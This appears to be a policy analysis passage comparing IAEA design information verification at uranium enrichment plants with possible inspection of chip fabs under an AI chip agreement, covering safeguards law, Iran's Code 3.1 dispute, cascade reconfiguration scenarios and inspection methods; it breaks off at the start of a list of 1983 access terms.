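# Design information verification at enrichment plants as a precedent for monitoring chip fabs

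## Enrichment plants, chip fabs and the question of switched production

Design information verification (DIV) is an on-site check at nuclear facilities by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's layout, equipment and pipework with the description the state was required to declare. At a uranium enrichment plant they look, among other things, for changes that would let the operator make weapons material instead of the declared reactor fuel. Some researchers who want states to be able to restrict the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence have taken an interest in DIV, noting that chips are also made in large factories that a state can declare and inspectors can visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) includes DIV in a hypothetical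 system for keeping account of AI chips, but presents the system as an example of what could work, not as a policy recommendation.

Enrichment plants and chip factories ("fabs") pose the same basic problem for inspectors, because the operator of a legal, declared factory can make a forbidden product with much the same equipment. Knowing where the factory is, or even that it is running at full capacity, is not enough to establish what it makes.

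A record of a facility's layout is more useful the more the layout determines what the facility makes. What a group of centrifuges produces depends largely on how pipes connect them, whereas a fab's operator can switch from one chip to another by changing masks and software settings, without moving any machines.

### How uranium enrichment works

Mined uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ slightly in mass. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, according to the World Nuclear Association's industry overview, *Uranium Enrichment*.

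In the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, low enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and would need further processing before anyone could use it in an explosive. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 per cent or more, and the agency treats it as directly usable, although weapon designers prefer a share above 90 per cent. The agency also defines a "significant quantity" (SQ) as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. For HEU, that is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235.

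All plants operating today use centrifuges. A separate plant first converts the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Inside each centrifuge a rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more and drives the heavier molecules towards the wall, so the gas near the axis contains slightly more uranium-235. The two kinds of molecule differ in mass by only about one per cent, so a single centrifuge achieves very little. Operators therefore connect many centrifuges in a cascade, in which the slightly enriched gas moves forward to the next centrifuge and the slightly depleted gas moves back to the previous one. The gas that enters the plant is the feed. It leaves in two streams, the enriched product and the depleted tails.

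The physicist John Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, sets out the arithmetic. The uranium that goes in must equal the uranium that comes out, and the same holds for uranium-235 alone. Put together, these two balances give the mass of feed $F$ that a plant needs for a mass of product $P$:

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_p - x_t}{x_f - x_t}$$

Here $x_p$, $x_f$ and $x_t$ are the shares of uranium-235 in product, feed and tails. For 5 per cent fuel made from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent left in the tails, the ratio is 11.75, so each kilogram of fuel takes nearly twelve kilograms of feed.

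The feed ratio does not measure how hard the sorting is, so the industry also uses separative work, measured in separative work units (SWU). It depends only on the amount of material and the same three concentrations, whatever the technology. A kilogram of 5 per cent fuel takes 7.29 SWU at Holdren's values. Stripping more uranium-235 out of the tails saves feed but requires more work. The World Nuclear Association gives 7.9 SWU when the tails hold 0.25 per cent and 8.9 SWU when they hold 0.20 per cent. Fuel for a large power reactor requires about 146,000 SWU a year, which about 2,900 modern centrifuges can deliver.

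Separative work also explains why a fuel plant is sensitive. Most of the work comes early, while the plant is removing the bulk of the uranium-238, and the mass left to process shrinks as enrichment rises. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes about 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. A state with a stock of reactor fuel at 5 per cent and a working plant would therefore need to do only the remaining 29 per cent or so.

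The World Nuclear Association remarks that uranium for weapons would have to come from plants specially designed for it. That sits awkwardly with what inspectors worry about. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for designers and operators, names three things that safeguards at a declared plant must detect in time:

- the diversion of declared uranium from the plant's normal flow;
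- the production of extra material at ordinary enrichment from feed that the operator has kept off the books;
- enrichment above the declared maximum, to HEU in particular.

The two statements are probably compatible. A plant designed for fuel is poorly suited to making weapons material as it stands, so a cheating operator has a reason to reconfigure it by changing how the centrifuges are connected or run. An inspector may be able to detect that change.

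### How a fab makes a chip

A fab makes chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that measure 300 millimetres across in the most advanced factories. One wafer usually carries many copies of the same chip, which are called "dies" before they are cut apart. Machines build the circuits in layers. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator, and another spreads a light-sensitive coating on top. A lithography machine then uses light to print the pattern of a plate, called a mask, in the coating. Developing the coating uncovers parts of the film, which an etching machine removes. Other machines implant atoms that alter the silicon's electrical behaviour, polish the surface flat, clean it and measure the result. The process repeats for the next layer. An advanced wafer takes months to go through many hundreds of steps.

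The industry calls the machines tools, and a set of tools that can do the same step is a tool group. The ordered list of steps is the process flow. At each step, a set of software settings called a recipe sets the gas mixture, temperature, duration and so on. The masks carry the chip design, and every design needs its own set. An enrichment plant has no close equivalent to the mask, a portable object that determines much of what the product is and that staff routinely swap.

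A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "five-nanometre" (the number is now a label and no longer the size of any particular feature). Engineers design chips to the rules of a node, and a fab running that node can make designs from many customers side by side. These can include both AI chips that an agreement would restrict and chips for other uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reported that most AI chips came from versions of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's five-nanometre node, that probably only two or three plants could run this node, and that some of the same processes also produced smartphone chips.

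A finished wafer needs more work before its chips can be used. Technicians test the dies with fine electrical probes, a saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate dies, and a packaging plant mounts the good ones on a base with external connections. Packaging often happens in another building or another country.

Packaging is a large part of what makes an AI accelerator useful. An accelerator is a processor built for the matrix calculations used to train and run AI models, and much of its area holds units that multiply and add numbers in bulk. Memory limits how fast these units can work, because a large model's numbers have to travel from memory to the processor again and again. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up this transfer. Its makers stack memory chips and connect them vertically, and the packaging plant places the stacks right beside the processor, where thousands of short connections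 can carry data at once. An Nvidia H100, the accelerator that policy proposals tend to use as a unit of measurement, has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Two or three companies dominate HBM production, which has its own lines, so a line that makes processor dies for accelerators can run without any HBM on site.

### The kind of agreement that would make switching a violation

No international rule currently prohibits switching a production line from phone chips to AI accelerators. The switch would violate an agreement that let fabs operate but limited accelerators to declared amounts or declared lines, or banned them entirely. Even under a complete ban, inspectors would have fabs to monitor, because the same factories would continue making chips for phones and ordinary computers.

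No such agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that illustrates what one could look like. It would require monitoring of new AI chips from fabrication through HBM production, testing, packaging and assembly, until they are in declared data centres. Production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place. A council led by the United States and China could also cap the yearly output of AI chips to prevent any party from stockpiling them and then leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for these measures does not exist.

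Scher and colleagues also leave open which chips count, which a fab inspector would need to know. Uranium is easier to classify, because a laboratory can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample and compare it with a threshold. For chips, they write that no bright line separates AI chips from others. In data centres they avoid the problem by using total computing capacity, so that any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s is monitored. For production they defer the definitions to an annex that nobody has written. Elsewhere in the same commentary they are more confident, and say that current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplying circuits. Both statements can be true of a finished, packaged chip that an expert is free to examine, but neither helps much with a half-processed wafer, which has no memory attached and whose circuits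 are incomplete.

Inspectors at an enrichment plant base their plans on a quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the 16-H100 threshold is any guide to what a chip agreement would cover, the corresponding amount at a fab is tiny, because about sixty H100 dies, each a little over 800 square millimetres, fit on one wafer. Some would be defective, and the good ones would still need packaging and memory. A violation of military or strategic importance would presumably involve many thousands of chips, but those would still take up just hundreds of wafers, and a large fab starts tens of thousands of wafers every month.

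### Secret fabs, hidden machines and reassigned lines

A state that wanted more accelerators than it had declared could build a secret fab. It could also install undeclared machines in a declared fab, perhaps in a room missing from the drawings. Or, without changing the building, it could run prohibited wafers on a line declared for something else (line reassignment).

Judging by the nuclear record, secret sites would be the first concern. Baker reviewed that record and found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. This could be because inspection deters diversion or because the states saw easier routes. The older safeguards system focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In three of the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities,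 the lead came mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

The order may be reversed for chipmaking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult", and Scher and colleagues point to the bottlenecks: a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced logic chips. They add that China has an emerging supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, so the bottlenecks could loosen. These are informed judgements, but no one has tested them against a state trying to hide a fab. If they are roughly right, a government that wanted to cheat would first consider using the fabs it already has.

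Baker proposes DIV as a way to detect hidden machines in a declared fab. Inspectors would check the building against its drawings to find secret rooms, and would also monitor purchases of equipment and materials and whatever enters or leaves the site. The IAEA already does something close to this when it looks for undeclared equipment in a nuclear plant, and applying the method to fabs seems fairly straightforward.

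Baker's list does not include line reassignment as a separate route. The nearest entry is under-reported production, where a state declares its machines correctly but understates how much they make. Baker's remedies are instruments on the machines or their power supply to track output, checks on purchases of materials, and monitoring at the perimeter for undeclared chips. These all detect discrepancies in quantity, which an operator who reassigns a line need not create. The wafer count can be accurate, the purchases can be in proportion to it, and the chips can leave by the main gate with papers that describe them as something else. Detecting the reassignment requires examining what is on the wafers or finding evidence of it in how the line is set up. Published proposals would place inspectors inside fabs to look for unauthorised production, and *Verification methods for international AI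 agreements* (2024) proposes that they examine sample chips partway through manufacture, although the aim there is to confirm that the chips contain agreed hardware features.

The closest nuclear counterpart to a reassigned line is enrichment above the declared maximum, in which a state uses declared machines in a declared hall to make an undeclared product. The IAEA uses design information to check for this violation, and its inspectors enter cascade halls to look for altered piping, added valves and new points where someone could draw off gas. It is much less clear whether inspectors could find anything comparable to look at in a fab.

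## What an enrichment plant declares and what a reconfigured cascade would change

An inspector who finds an unfamiliar valve in a cascade hall can object to it only if the state has already told the IAEA what the hall contains. States give this information under safeguards agreements. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude one with the agency. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities.

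### The legal duty to describe a plant

The agreements follow an IAEA model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. It does not quantify "timely" or "significant", and the IAEA chose the numbers itself.

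Paragraphs 42 to 48 deal with design information. For each facility, a state must describe:

- its purpose, nominal capacity and location;
- the general arrangement of the building and main equipment, and how nuclear material moves through them;
- the features that bear on accounting, containment and surveillance;
- the operator's own procedures for measuring material and keeping track of it.

Paragraph 49 requires much less for nuclear material customarily used outside such facilities. The state reports what the material is for, where it is, who uses it and how the user accounts for it. The state does not have to provide a layout, so inspectors have no drawing to compare with the building.

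The model agreement also restricts the IAEA, which may require only the minimum information it needs and must protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers some drawings especially sensitive, it can ask the agency to examine them on the state's own premises. The state then doesn't have to send them to Vienna, as long as inspectors can return to examine them again.

The legal basis of DIV is a single sentence in paragraph 48, which allows the agency, working with the state, to send inspectors to check a plant against its declared design. It sets no schedule or minimum number of visits. Paragraph 47 requires the agency to re-examine the design information when operating conditions change, safeguards technology develops or experience warrants it, so a plant's declaration remains subject to review for as long as the plant is under safeguards.

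### What the questionnaire covers

States supply most of this on a standard form, the design information questionnaire (DIQ), which has a separate version for each type of facility. Two editions of the enrichment plant version are public, both from countries that have nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection voluntarily. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the *Isotopic Enrichment Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026). The American edition is form N-75, the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2020). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since replaced it with a May 2024 edition, which it lists under *IAEA Form N-75* (2024). The British and American forms each have thirty numbered items and are nearly identical.

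The operator normally fills in the design information questionnaire, since only the operator knows the plant well enough. In the United States, licensed operators submit the form to the NRC, which provides it to the IAEA, according to the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Design Information Questionnaire*. The 2020 form gives an estimate of 360 hours of work per response. The British form is marked "highly confidential", and anyone who receives a copy has to sign for it.

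The first items cover the plant's name, owner, purpose, status and normal working hours, a layout drawing and maps of the site. The layout drawing has to show fences, entrances, storage areas, laboratories and the routes along which nuclear material travels. The operator then attaches a general flow diagram marking where feed enters and where product, tails and waste leave, and describes the process in normal operation. The operator also gives the design capacity in tonnes of separative work a year, the maximum power consumption in megawatts, and a forecast of how much of each feed and product the plant will handle.

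The items most directly relevant to weapons are in the part about material. The operator gives the chemical form, throughput and enrichment range of the feed, product and tails, and indicates whether normal operation involves blending or recycling. The operator also gives the plant's "maximum capability as concentration of top product", which means the highest enrichment it can reach. The form specifies natural uranium as the feed for this figure, so a plant can exceed it with feed that is already enriched, even if the operator's answer was correct.

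Much of the rest is bookkeeping. For every measurement point, the operator explains how staff take samples, which instruments they use, how often they calibrate them and how large the errors are. Other items cover maintenance, including how staff confirm that a vessel is empty, and eventual decommissioning. No item explicitly requires the number of centrifuges or a list of valves. The attached drawings and diagrams are the main record of how cascades are connected, so the declaration's usefulness in guarding against reconfiguration depends heavily on how detailed they are.

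### From the declaration to the measurement points

Inspectors first examine the declaration at a desk, a step called design information examination (DIE). The American form also serves as their checklist. They can look for gaps and contradictions, such as a declared output that the declared capacity could not produce.

The main use of the information is to plan how the agency will measure the plant's uranium. Under paragraph 46 of the model agreement, the IAEA divides the plant into material balance areas, and selects key measurement points where it can determine what enters, leaves and remains in each area. At the end of an accounting period it calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

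$$\text{MUF} = (I_0 + R - S) - I_1$$

Here $I_0$ is the amount in the area at the start, $R$ is what has come in, $S$ is what has gone out, and $I_1$ is what the operator finds at the end by taking a physical inventory. Scales and samples are never perfect, so the result is rarely zero. Paragraph 30 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the result.

Paragraph 46 also contains criteria for drawing the boundaries. The size of an area should depend on how accurately the agency can close the balance, presumably because a small percentage error on a very large flow could hide a significant quantity. The agency should use walls and other containment to ensure that it measures the whole flow. A state may request a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. At an enrichment plant, the cascade hall is the obvious candidate because its owners guard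 their centrifuge technology closely. Inspectors can then account for the gas entering and leaving the hall without studying the machines.

This accounting works only if the drawings are right. If the operator brings undeclared uranium into a cascade through an undeclared connection, enriches it and removes it through another, neither flow passes a measurement point and the equation still balances. Inspectors can deal with this gap by checking on site that the declared entrances and exits are the only ones, which is one reason for doing DIV.

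### When the information is due

Under the model agreement, a state should provide design information for a new plant as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. The agency and each state set the specific deadline in a second document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which covers the details of implementation. In its original form, Code 3.1 of that document normally gave a state until 180 days before nuclear material first entered the plant. Under that rule, a state could build most of an enrichment plant and install the centrifuges without disclosing the project until about six months before start-up.

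After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. As part of its response, the IAEA's Board of Governors tightened the deadline for submitting design information in February 1992. Under the rule now called modified Code 3.1, a state must give the agency preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, according to the IAEA's guide for plant designers. The guide applies the same rule to changes at existing plants, where the duty begins with the decision to make or authorise the change.

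States had to report modifications in advance even before 1992. Paragraph 45 of the model agreement requires information about any change relevant to safeguards "sufficiently in advance for the safeguards procedures to be adjusted when necessary". Because this duty is in the agreement itself, it binds a state whichever version of Code 3.1 it follows. The IAEA relied on the safeguards agreement when it complained that Iran had, in words quoted by Crisis Group, made "a substantial change in the design information" of its Fordow plant without telling the agency first.

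"Sufficiently in advance" and "relevant" are both open to interpretation. US regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, settle this with a list of modification types in each plant's licence or certificate. The operator must report a modification of a listed type at least 180 days before work begins, except in emergencies. The operator must report any other relevant modification only after completing it, along with the next report on changes in the plant's stock of material. The 180 days' notice therefore depends on someone having anticipated the type of modification and listed it.

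### Iran's dispute over modified Code 3.1

Iran's safeguards agreement, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), has been in force since May 1974. Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in 2003. In 2007 it said it would return to the older rule because its parliament had never ratified the new one.

The difference became important in September 2009, when the world learned that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Qom, now known as Fordow. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". His claim would have been defensible under the 180-day rule, because the plant was not yet operating. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, argued that Iran was still bound by the 2003 rule and had broken it. Five days later the IAEA's director general confirmed a violation.

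The legal disagreement depends on paragraph 39 of the model agreement, which allows the agency and the state to change the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement without amending the safeguards agreement. The IAEA infers that one party cannot reverse a change alone, and the text seems to support this reading. The paragraph also weakens the argument from ratification, since its purpose is to let the parties make such changes without the formalities of a treaty amendment, although Iran could answer that its own law decides who may bind it. Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council passed several resolutions that required Iran to apply the provision. Iran did not comply with most of their demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

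Iran applied the modified rule again under the nuclear deal of 2015 and stopped in February 2021. By June 2025 it was making the broader claim that modified Code 3.1 "does not constitute a safeguards obligation". The blog post *iran response to iaea board report* (2025) quotes and disputes this claim. Paragraph 42 makes the claim hard to sustain because it requires the Subsidiary Arrangements to specify the time limits for new facilities, and this requirement would have little effect if a state could ignore those limits. In a resolution, the Board of the IAEA (2026) stressed Iran's "legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1" and repeated that Iran cannot amend or suspend its agreement unilaterally.

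Iran and the IAEA now disagree about more than deadlines. In 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to verify its design but called this off in June of that year, the month in which Israel and the United States began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote that the attacks and the threat of more made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency asked again to verify the plant's design on 6 February, according to its report to the Board (IAEA, 2026).

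Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that inspectors had still not seen the Isfahan plant by 13 November 2026 and that the agency described itself as "increasingly concerned". Iran had not shown it the design plans either, according to CNA (2026), which carried the same story. In *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it* (2026), the Associated Press reported that Iran maintains talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under threat of attack, but also reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allow. The agency therefore has a declaration that the plant exists but no verified baseline. If Iran lets inspectors in later, they will have no earlier record to check the plant against for changes.

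### What reconfiguration alters in the record

A reconfigured plant can differ from its baseline in several places, and only some of the differences are visible in the hall.

| What the operator changes | Where the declaration covers it | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between cascades | Flow diagram and process description | New or moved pipes, unless suitable ones were already there |
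| Feed and withdrawal points | Facility description, which marks these points | New connections, and cylinders in unexpected places |
| Valve settings | Flowsheet for normal operation | The positions of the valves |
| Feed material | Enrichment range of the feed, and any recycling | Nothing in the pipework, but different measurements of the gas and cylinders |
| Operating pattern | Normal operating mode and expected throughput | A part of the plant that no longer delivers its usual product |

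The first two rows describe physical work. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) consider this kind of reconfiguration in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a Princeton study for the US Department of Energy. In their scenario, the operator has to change the piping between cascades and install new stations for feeding and withdrawing gas. They expect this to take quite a bit longer than the next step, in which the gas settles at its new levels of enrichment. Inspectors therefore have the best chance of seeing the slowest part of the preparation.

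Neither advantage is certain. An operator may have installed alternative connections in advance, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as bypassing a faulty cascade or making several grades of fuel. The operator could then switch between arrangements by opening and closing valves. Photographs of the pipes before and after the switch would differ only in the valve positions, which the operator could reset before a visit. An inspector can still use the baseline to judge what the plant could do, because the pipework shows which arrangements are possible. The agency needs other evidence to establish what the plant did between visits.

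An operator can produce more highly enriched uranium by changing the feed, without even adjusting the valves. A cascade raises the uranium-235 concentration of whatever enters it, so richer feed gives a richer product. A cascade built for natural uranium can further enrich uranium that is already enriched, though inefficiently. The plant would then be operating outside its declared enrichment ranges while still matching its design drawings.

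In these last two cases, an enrichment plant resembles a fab more than the contrast between fixed pipes and portable masks suggests, because the operator changes the product and leaves the hall much as it was. The two still differ in degree, since a large and fast switch to weapons material is likely to need new pipework at a plant built only for fuel, while a fab can routinely switch between chips on the same node. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can also compare the enrichment range declared in the DIQ with a measurement from any pipe or cylinder they can reach.

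### How much a reconfigured plant could make

Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that illicit modifications in "a small corner" of a centrifuge plant could take enrichment past the 20 per cent threshold for HEU. A cheating operator would not have to convert the whole plant, because the rest of it does most of the separative work by making ordinary fuel.

Goldston and colleagues use a reference plant from earlier safeguards research, with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year (four million SWU), enough to supply fuel for about thirty large reactors. The plant has eight units, each with a capacity of 500 tonnes a year. They calculate that if the operator reconfigured just one unit, the plant could produce about 17 SQ of weapons-grade uranium a month, nominally enough for 17 nuclear explosives.

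The result depends on several assumptions:

- The other seven units go on enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent, and their product becomes the feed of the converted unit.
- The operator has ten days' worth of this 5 per cent product in store at the beginning.
- Natural uranium continues to arrive without interruption.
- The operator wants speed, and accepts an arrangement that wastes both separative capacity and uranium.
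- The clock starts when the converted unit is already running. The time for changing the pipework and for letting the gas settle comes on top.

Without the stock, the figure falls to 12 SQ a month, which the plant could sustain for as long as natural uranium came in. The higher rate presumably lasts only about a month, until the stock is gone. Delivering fuel promptly, so that little accumulates on site, would therefore reduce what an operator could make quickly.

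The scenario is also wasteful. It roughly halves the rate of production and cuts the total yield from a given stock of 5 per cent uranium to about a sixth, compared with an idealised calculation in which no separative work is lost. A more patient operator could presumably do better than 17, but this would take more construction work and give inspectors more time to notice it.

Goldston and colleagues present these figures as only a qualitative indication of how urgent the problem is, not as a forecast. They chose round numbers for the centrifuges' properties and describe the scenarios as "no more than a guide" to the main factors. They give no separate estimate of how long the reconfiguration would take, but write in their summary that all the steps up to the first SQ could "perhaps" be finished in days. That is probably the least well-supported estimate in the study and the one on which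 the inspectors' chances depend most.

At the full rate, the scenario would also be hard to hide from customers, because the seven unmodified units send their entire output to the eighth and the plant delivers no reactor fuel. An operator who wanted just one SQ would need only about two and a half days of the seven units' output, at the sustained rate of 12 SQs a month. Customers might take a shortfall of this size for an ordinary delay. The converted unit also stops delivering its normal product, but the operator could tell the IAEA that it was down for maintenance, which units do need. If the operator gave such notices often, the agency would find it burdensome to follow up each one.

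### The one-month detection goal

The IAEA's traditional goal for HEU is to detect the diversion of one SQ within one month, which is roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. For LEU, which a state would first have to enrich further, the goal is one year. The IAEA (2026) explains in another report on Iran that these goals determine the frequency and intensity of verification. They are planning targets and do not guarantee that inspectors will find a diversion by the deadline.

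At 17 SQ a month, the reference plant would make one SQ in less than two days. If the converted unit started running just after an inspection and the next inspection came a month later, the agency could meet its timeliness goal and still discover the misuse only when the state had material for about 17 weapons. If the operator had to spend the first ten days of that month installing pipework (a figure chosen for illustration), the total would drop to about 11 SQ. To catch the operator before the first SQ was complete, inspectors would have to find the change during construction or within a day or two of start-up.

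Measuring stock monthly suits a store that already holds HEU, but a fuel plant declares none, and the one-year detection goal for its LEU is far too long for this scenario. Goldston and colleagues conclude that large plants are "a substantial challenge" to timely detection. They think automatic instruments could detect the activity quickly, provided false alarms are extremely rare and inspectors can follow up an alarm at short notice.

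The duty to report modifications in advance gives the agency more time than either goal does. If an honest operator announces new pipework when management approves it, inspectors can adjust their plans before work begins. A cheating operator will announce nothing, but any undeclared pipework that inspectors find in the hall is already a breach, even if the plant has produced no HEU, so they need not wait for a significant quantity to go missing. An operator who can switch to producing HEU with existing valves or a different feed commits no such visible breach beforehand, so inspectors would have to detect the enrichment itself within days.

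## How inspectors check a cascade hall

The IAEA first reviews an enrichment plant's design on paper, then follows its construction, and returns throughout the plant's working life to check for changes. Inspectors also measure the uranium, because some kinds of misuse do not show in the layout.

### From the questionnaire to the walk-through

The first step is the desk examination of the design information questionnaire. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012), a guide for designers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains that the IAEA uses the answers to list the equipment, systems and structures essential to the plant's declared operation. Inspectors can then concentrate on the items listed. This helps because an enrichment plant has very long runs of pipe, and a new cooling-water line is of little interest, while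 a new connection on a product header could be serious.

The IAEA also drafts a Facility Attachment, the part of the Subsidiary Arrangements that applies to a single plant, and negotiates it with the state and the operator. Even the first verification inside the cascade area follows the attachment's terms, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). The operator's concerns about secrecy can therefore limit the check before inspectors enter the building.

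Inspectors start visiting during construction to confirm that the plant will have its declared function and capacity. They sometimes come every month if a lot of work is under way. These visits are probably the most informative, since inspectors can still see pipes that floors and panels will later cover. Photographs from this period become the baseline for later visits.

The inspector walks the length of the finished hall to confirm its size, which limits how many centrifuges it can hold. Durst and colleagues advise designers to avoid sub-basements and other concealed spaces next to the hall, because inspectors would suspect that undeclared work was being done there. The inspector then traces the header pipes, looking for undeclared branches, changed connections between cascades, pipes that leave the hall unexpectedly, and equipment for feeding or withdrawing gas. Labels and colour codes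 make this much easier, because pipes for feed, product, tails, cooling water and compressed air all run through the same building.

Laughter and colleagues warn that if an inspector cannot see a pipe, the IAEA may be unable to rule out a hidden point for feeding or withdrawing gas. They advise designers to keep headers out of inaccessible spaces. Where this is impossible, the hidden section should be continuous and have no valves. It should also lie behind removable panels with switches that report any opening.

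To check the layout of a cascade hall, an inspector only needs to know where the centrifuges are and where their pipes lead. Rotors and bearings stay in their casings, and Durst and colleagues state explicitly that the IAEA does not need to verify them. This is encouraging for anyone considering inspections of chip fabs, because fab owners also guard their methods.

A difference between the hall and the record is an anomaly, which inspectors must explain before drawing any conclusion. The IAEA (1985) compared its approach to airport security, where staff treat every bag as if it might contain something forbidden without suspecting any particular passenger. It expected most anomalies to have innocent causes, such as mistakes in recording or measurement. If inspectors cannot explain an anomaly, or the operator refuses to let them in, the IAEA escalates the matter. According to Goldston and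 colleagues, the safeguards department would probably try first to settle it on technical grounds. The director general could then contact the state's foreign minister and, as a last resort, call a meeting of the Board of Governors within hours.

The IAEA re-examines the design information at least once a year and periodically verifies it on site. Once the plant is running, inspectors compare the cascades with the original photographs during short-notice visits. The photographs stay at the plant in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed, so neither side can alter them without the other noticing. At newer plants, inspectors also use laser scanners.

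### What inspectors can see and what instruments can measure

Around 1980, the United States was planning a large centrifuge plant with eight process buildings at Portsmouth, Ohio. Specialists from three national laboratories and Union Carbide, the company that ran the government's enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, looked for ways to inspect those buildings. Their report, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart et al., 1981), set three objectives and rated each method against them.

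| Method | Confirm that no HEU is present | Confirm the declared uranium inventories | Confirm the design information and reported operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation instruments (12 types) | Primary for 9 types | Primary for 7 types | Not relevant |
| Visual checks | Not relevant | Primary | Primary |
| Gas samples from the cascade | Supplemental | Not relevant | Not relevant |

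The ratings in the last column follow from what each method can detect. A radiation detector responds to uranium, so it cannot show where a pipe leads or detect a new pipe that is still empty. An inspector can see the new pipe but not the enrichment level, because uranium hexafluoride looks the same at 5 per cent and at 90 per cent and is hidden inside the pipe. Gordon and colleagues noted that a suitable instrument combined with a visual check might meet all three objectives.

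Gordon and colleagues then considered the possible ways of using the instruments. Five types of fixed monitor, in five locations, for two purposes and under three arrangements for installing and maintaining them, gave 150 combinations. Seven types of portable instrument, in the same locations and for the same purposes but under two arrangements for using them, gave another 140. They judged 171 of these 290 combinations irrelevant, 26 impracticable and 9 ineffective. That left 84, of which 77 could serve as a main method and 7 could only support another. They grouped methods that needed similar access, which reduced the 84 to 14 preliminary strategies. They then merged the most similar of these and added two combined strategies, leaving 10 candidates.

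None of the 290 combinations includes a visual check. The analysis no longer covered the objective of confirming the design information, because no radiation instrument could meet it. Gordon and colleagues reasoned that relying on visual checks alone would require frequent access to the hall, and that an inspector with such access should rely mainly on instruments and use visual checks as a supplement. They therefore assumed that any strategy that sent inspectors inside would include visual checks.

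This makes sense for detecting HEU, but inspectors then check the layout only when they have been let in for another reason. Four of the ten candidate strategies needed little or no entry. They relied on monitors on the roof or in wall openings, or on instruments that plant staff would install or carry, so an inspector would rarely see the pipes. Gordon and colleagues accepted that inspectors might still need some access to confirm that the assumptions behind such a strategy remained valid.

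The most intrusive option would have let inspectors carry instruments around the whole floor between once a week and once a month. Gordon and colleagues thought it had the best chance of detecting misuse but also the greatest risk of exposing technology. Adding fixed monitors would have reduced the visits to about one a quarter. Gordon and colleagues rejected having a plant employee carry a camera for the inspector, because the operator would control the camera and could misrepresent what it was showing.

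The ratings were judgements by a small group of Union Carbide employees who had consulted experts at the laboratories. Some were based on very limited experiments and preliminary calculations, and Gordon and colleagues stressed that nobody had yet shown whether the strategies would work. Their reasons for combining the two kinds of evidence depend much less on those uncertain details.

### The 1983 compromise on access

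The Portsmouth study was an American contribution to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which countries with centrifuge technology worked out with the IAEA how to inspect plants that used it. These countries had commercial and security reasons to fear inspectors in their cascade halls. IAEA inspectors are often foreign nationals, and careless inspection could leak details of a good centrifuge to a competitor or to a government that wanted to build a secret plant.

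One alternative was to keep inspectors out of the hall and monitor everything that crossed its boundary. The IAEA called this "complex, costly and intrusive", and after much debate the project's participants decided they could do without it if inspectors had some access to the hall. On 4 February 1983 they settled on limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA). *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* records their conclusion that LFUA, combined with inspections outside the hall, would meet the IAEA's objectives. The participants wanted the same rules to apply to every technology holder, presumably so that no company would have to reveal more than its competitors.

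The main terms are as follows:

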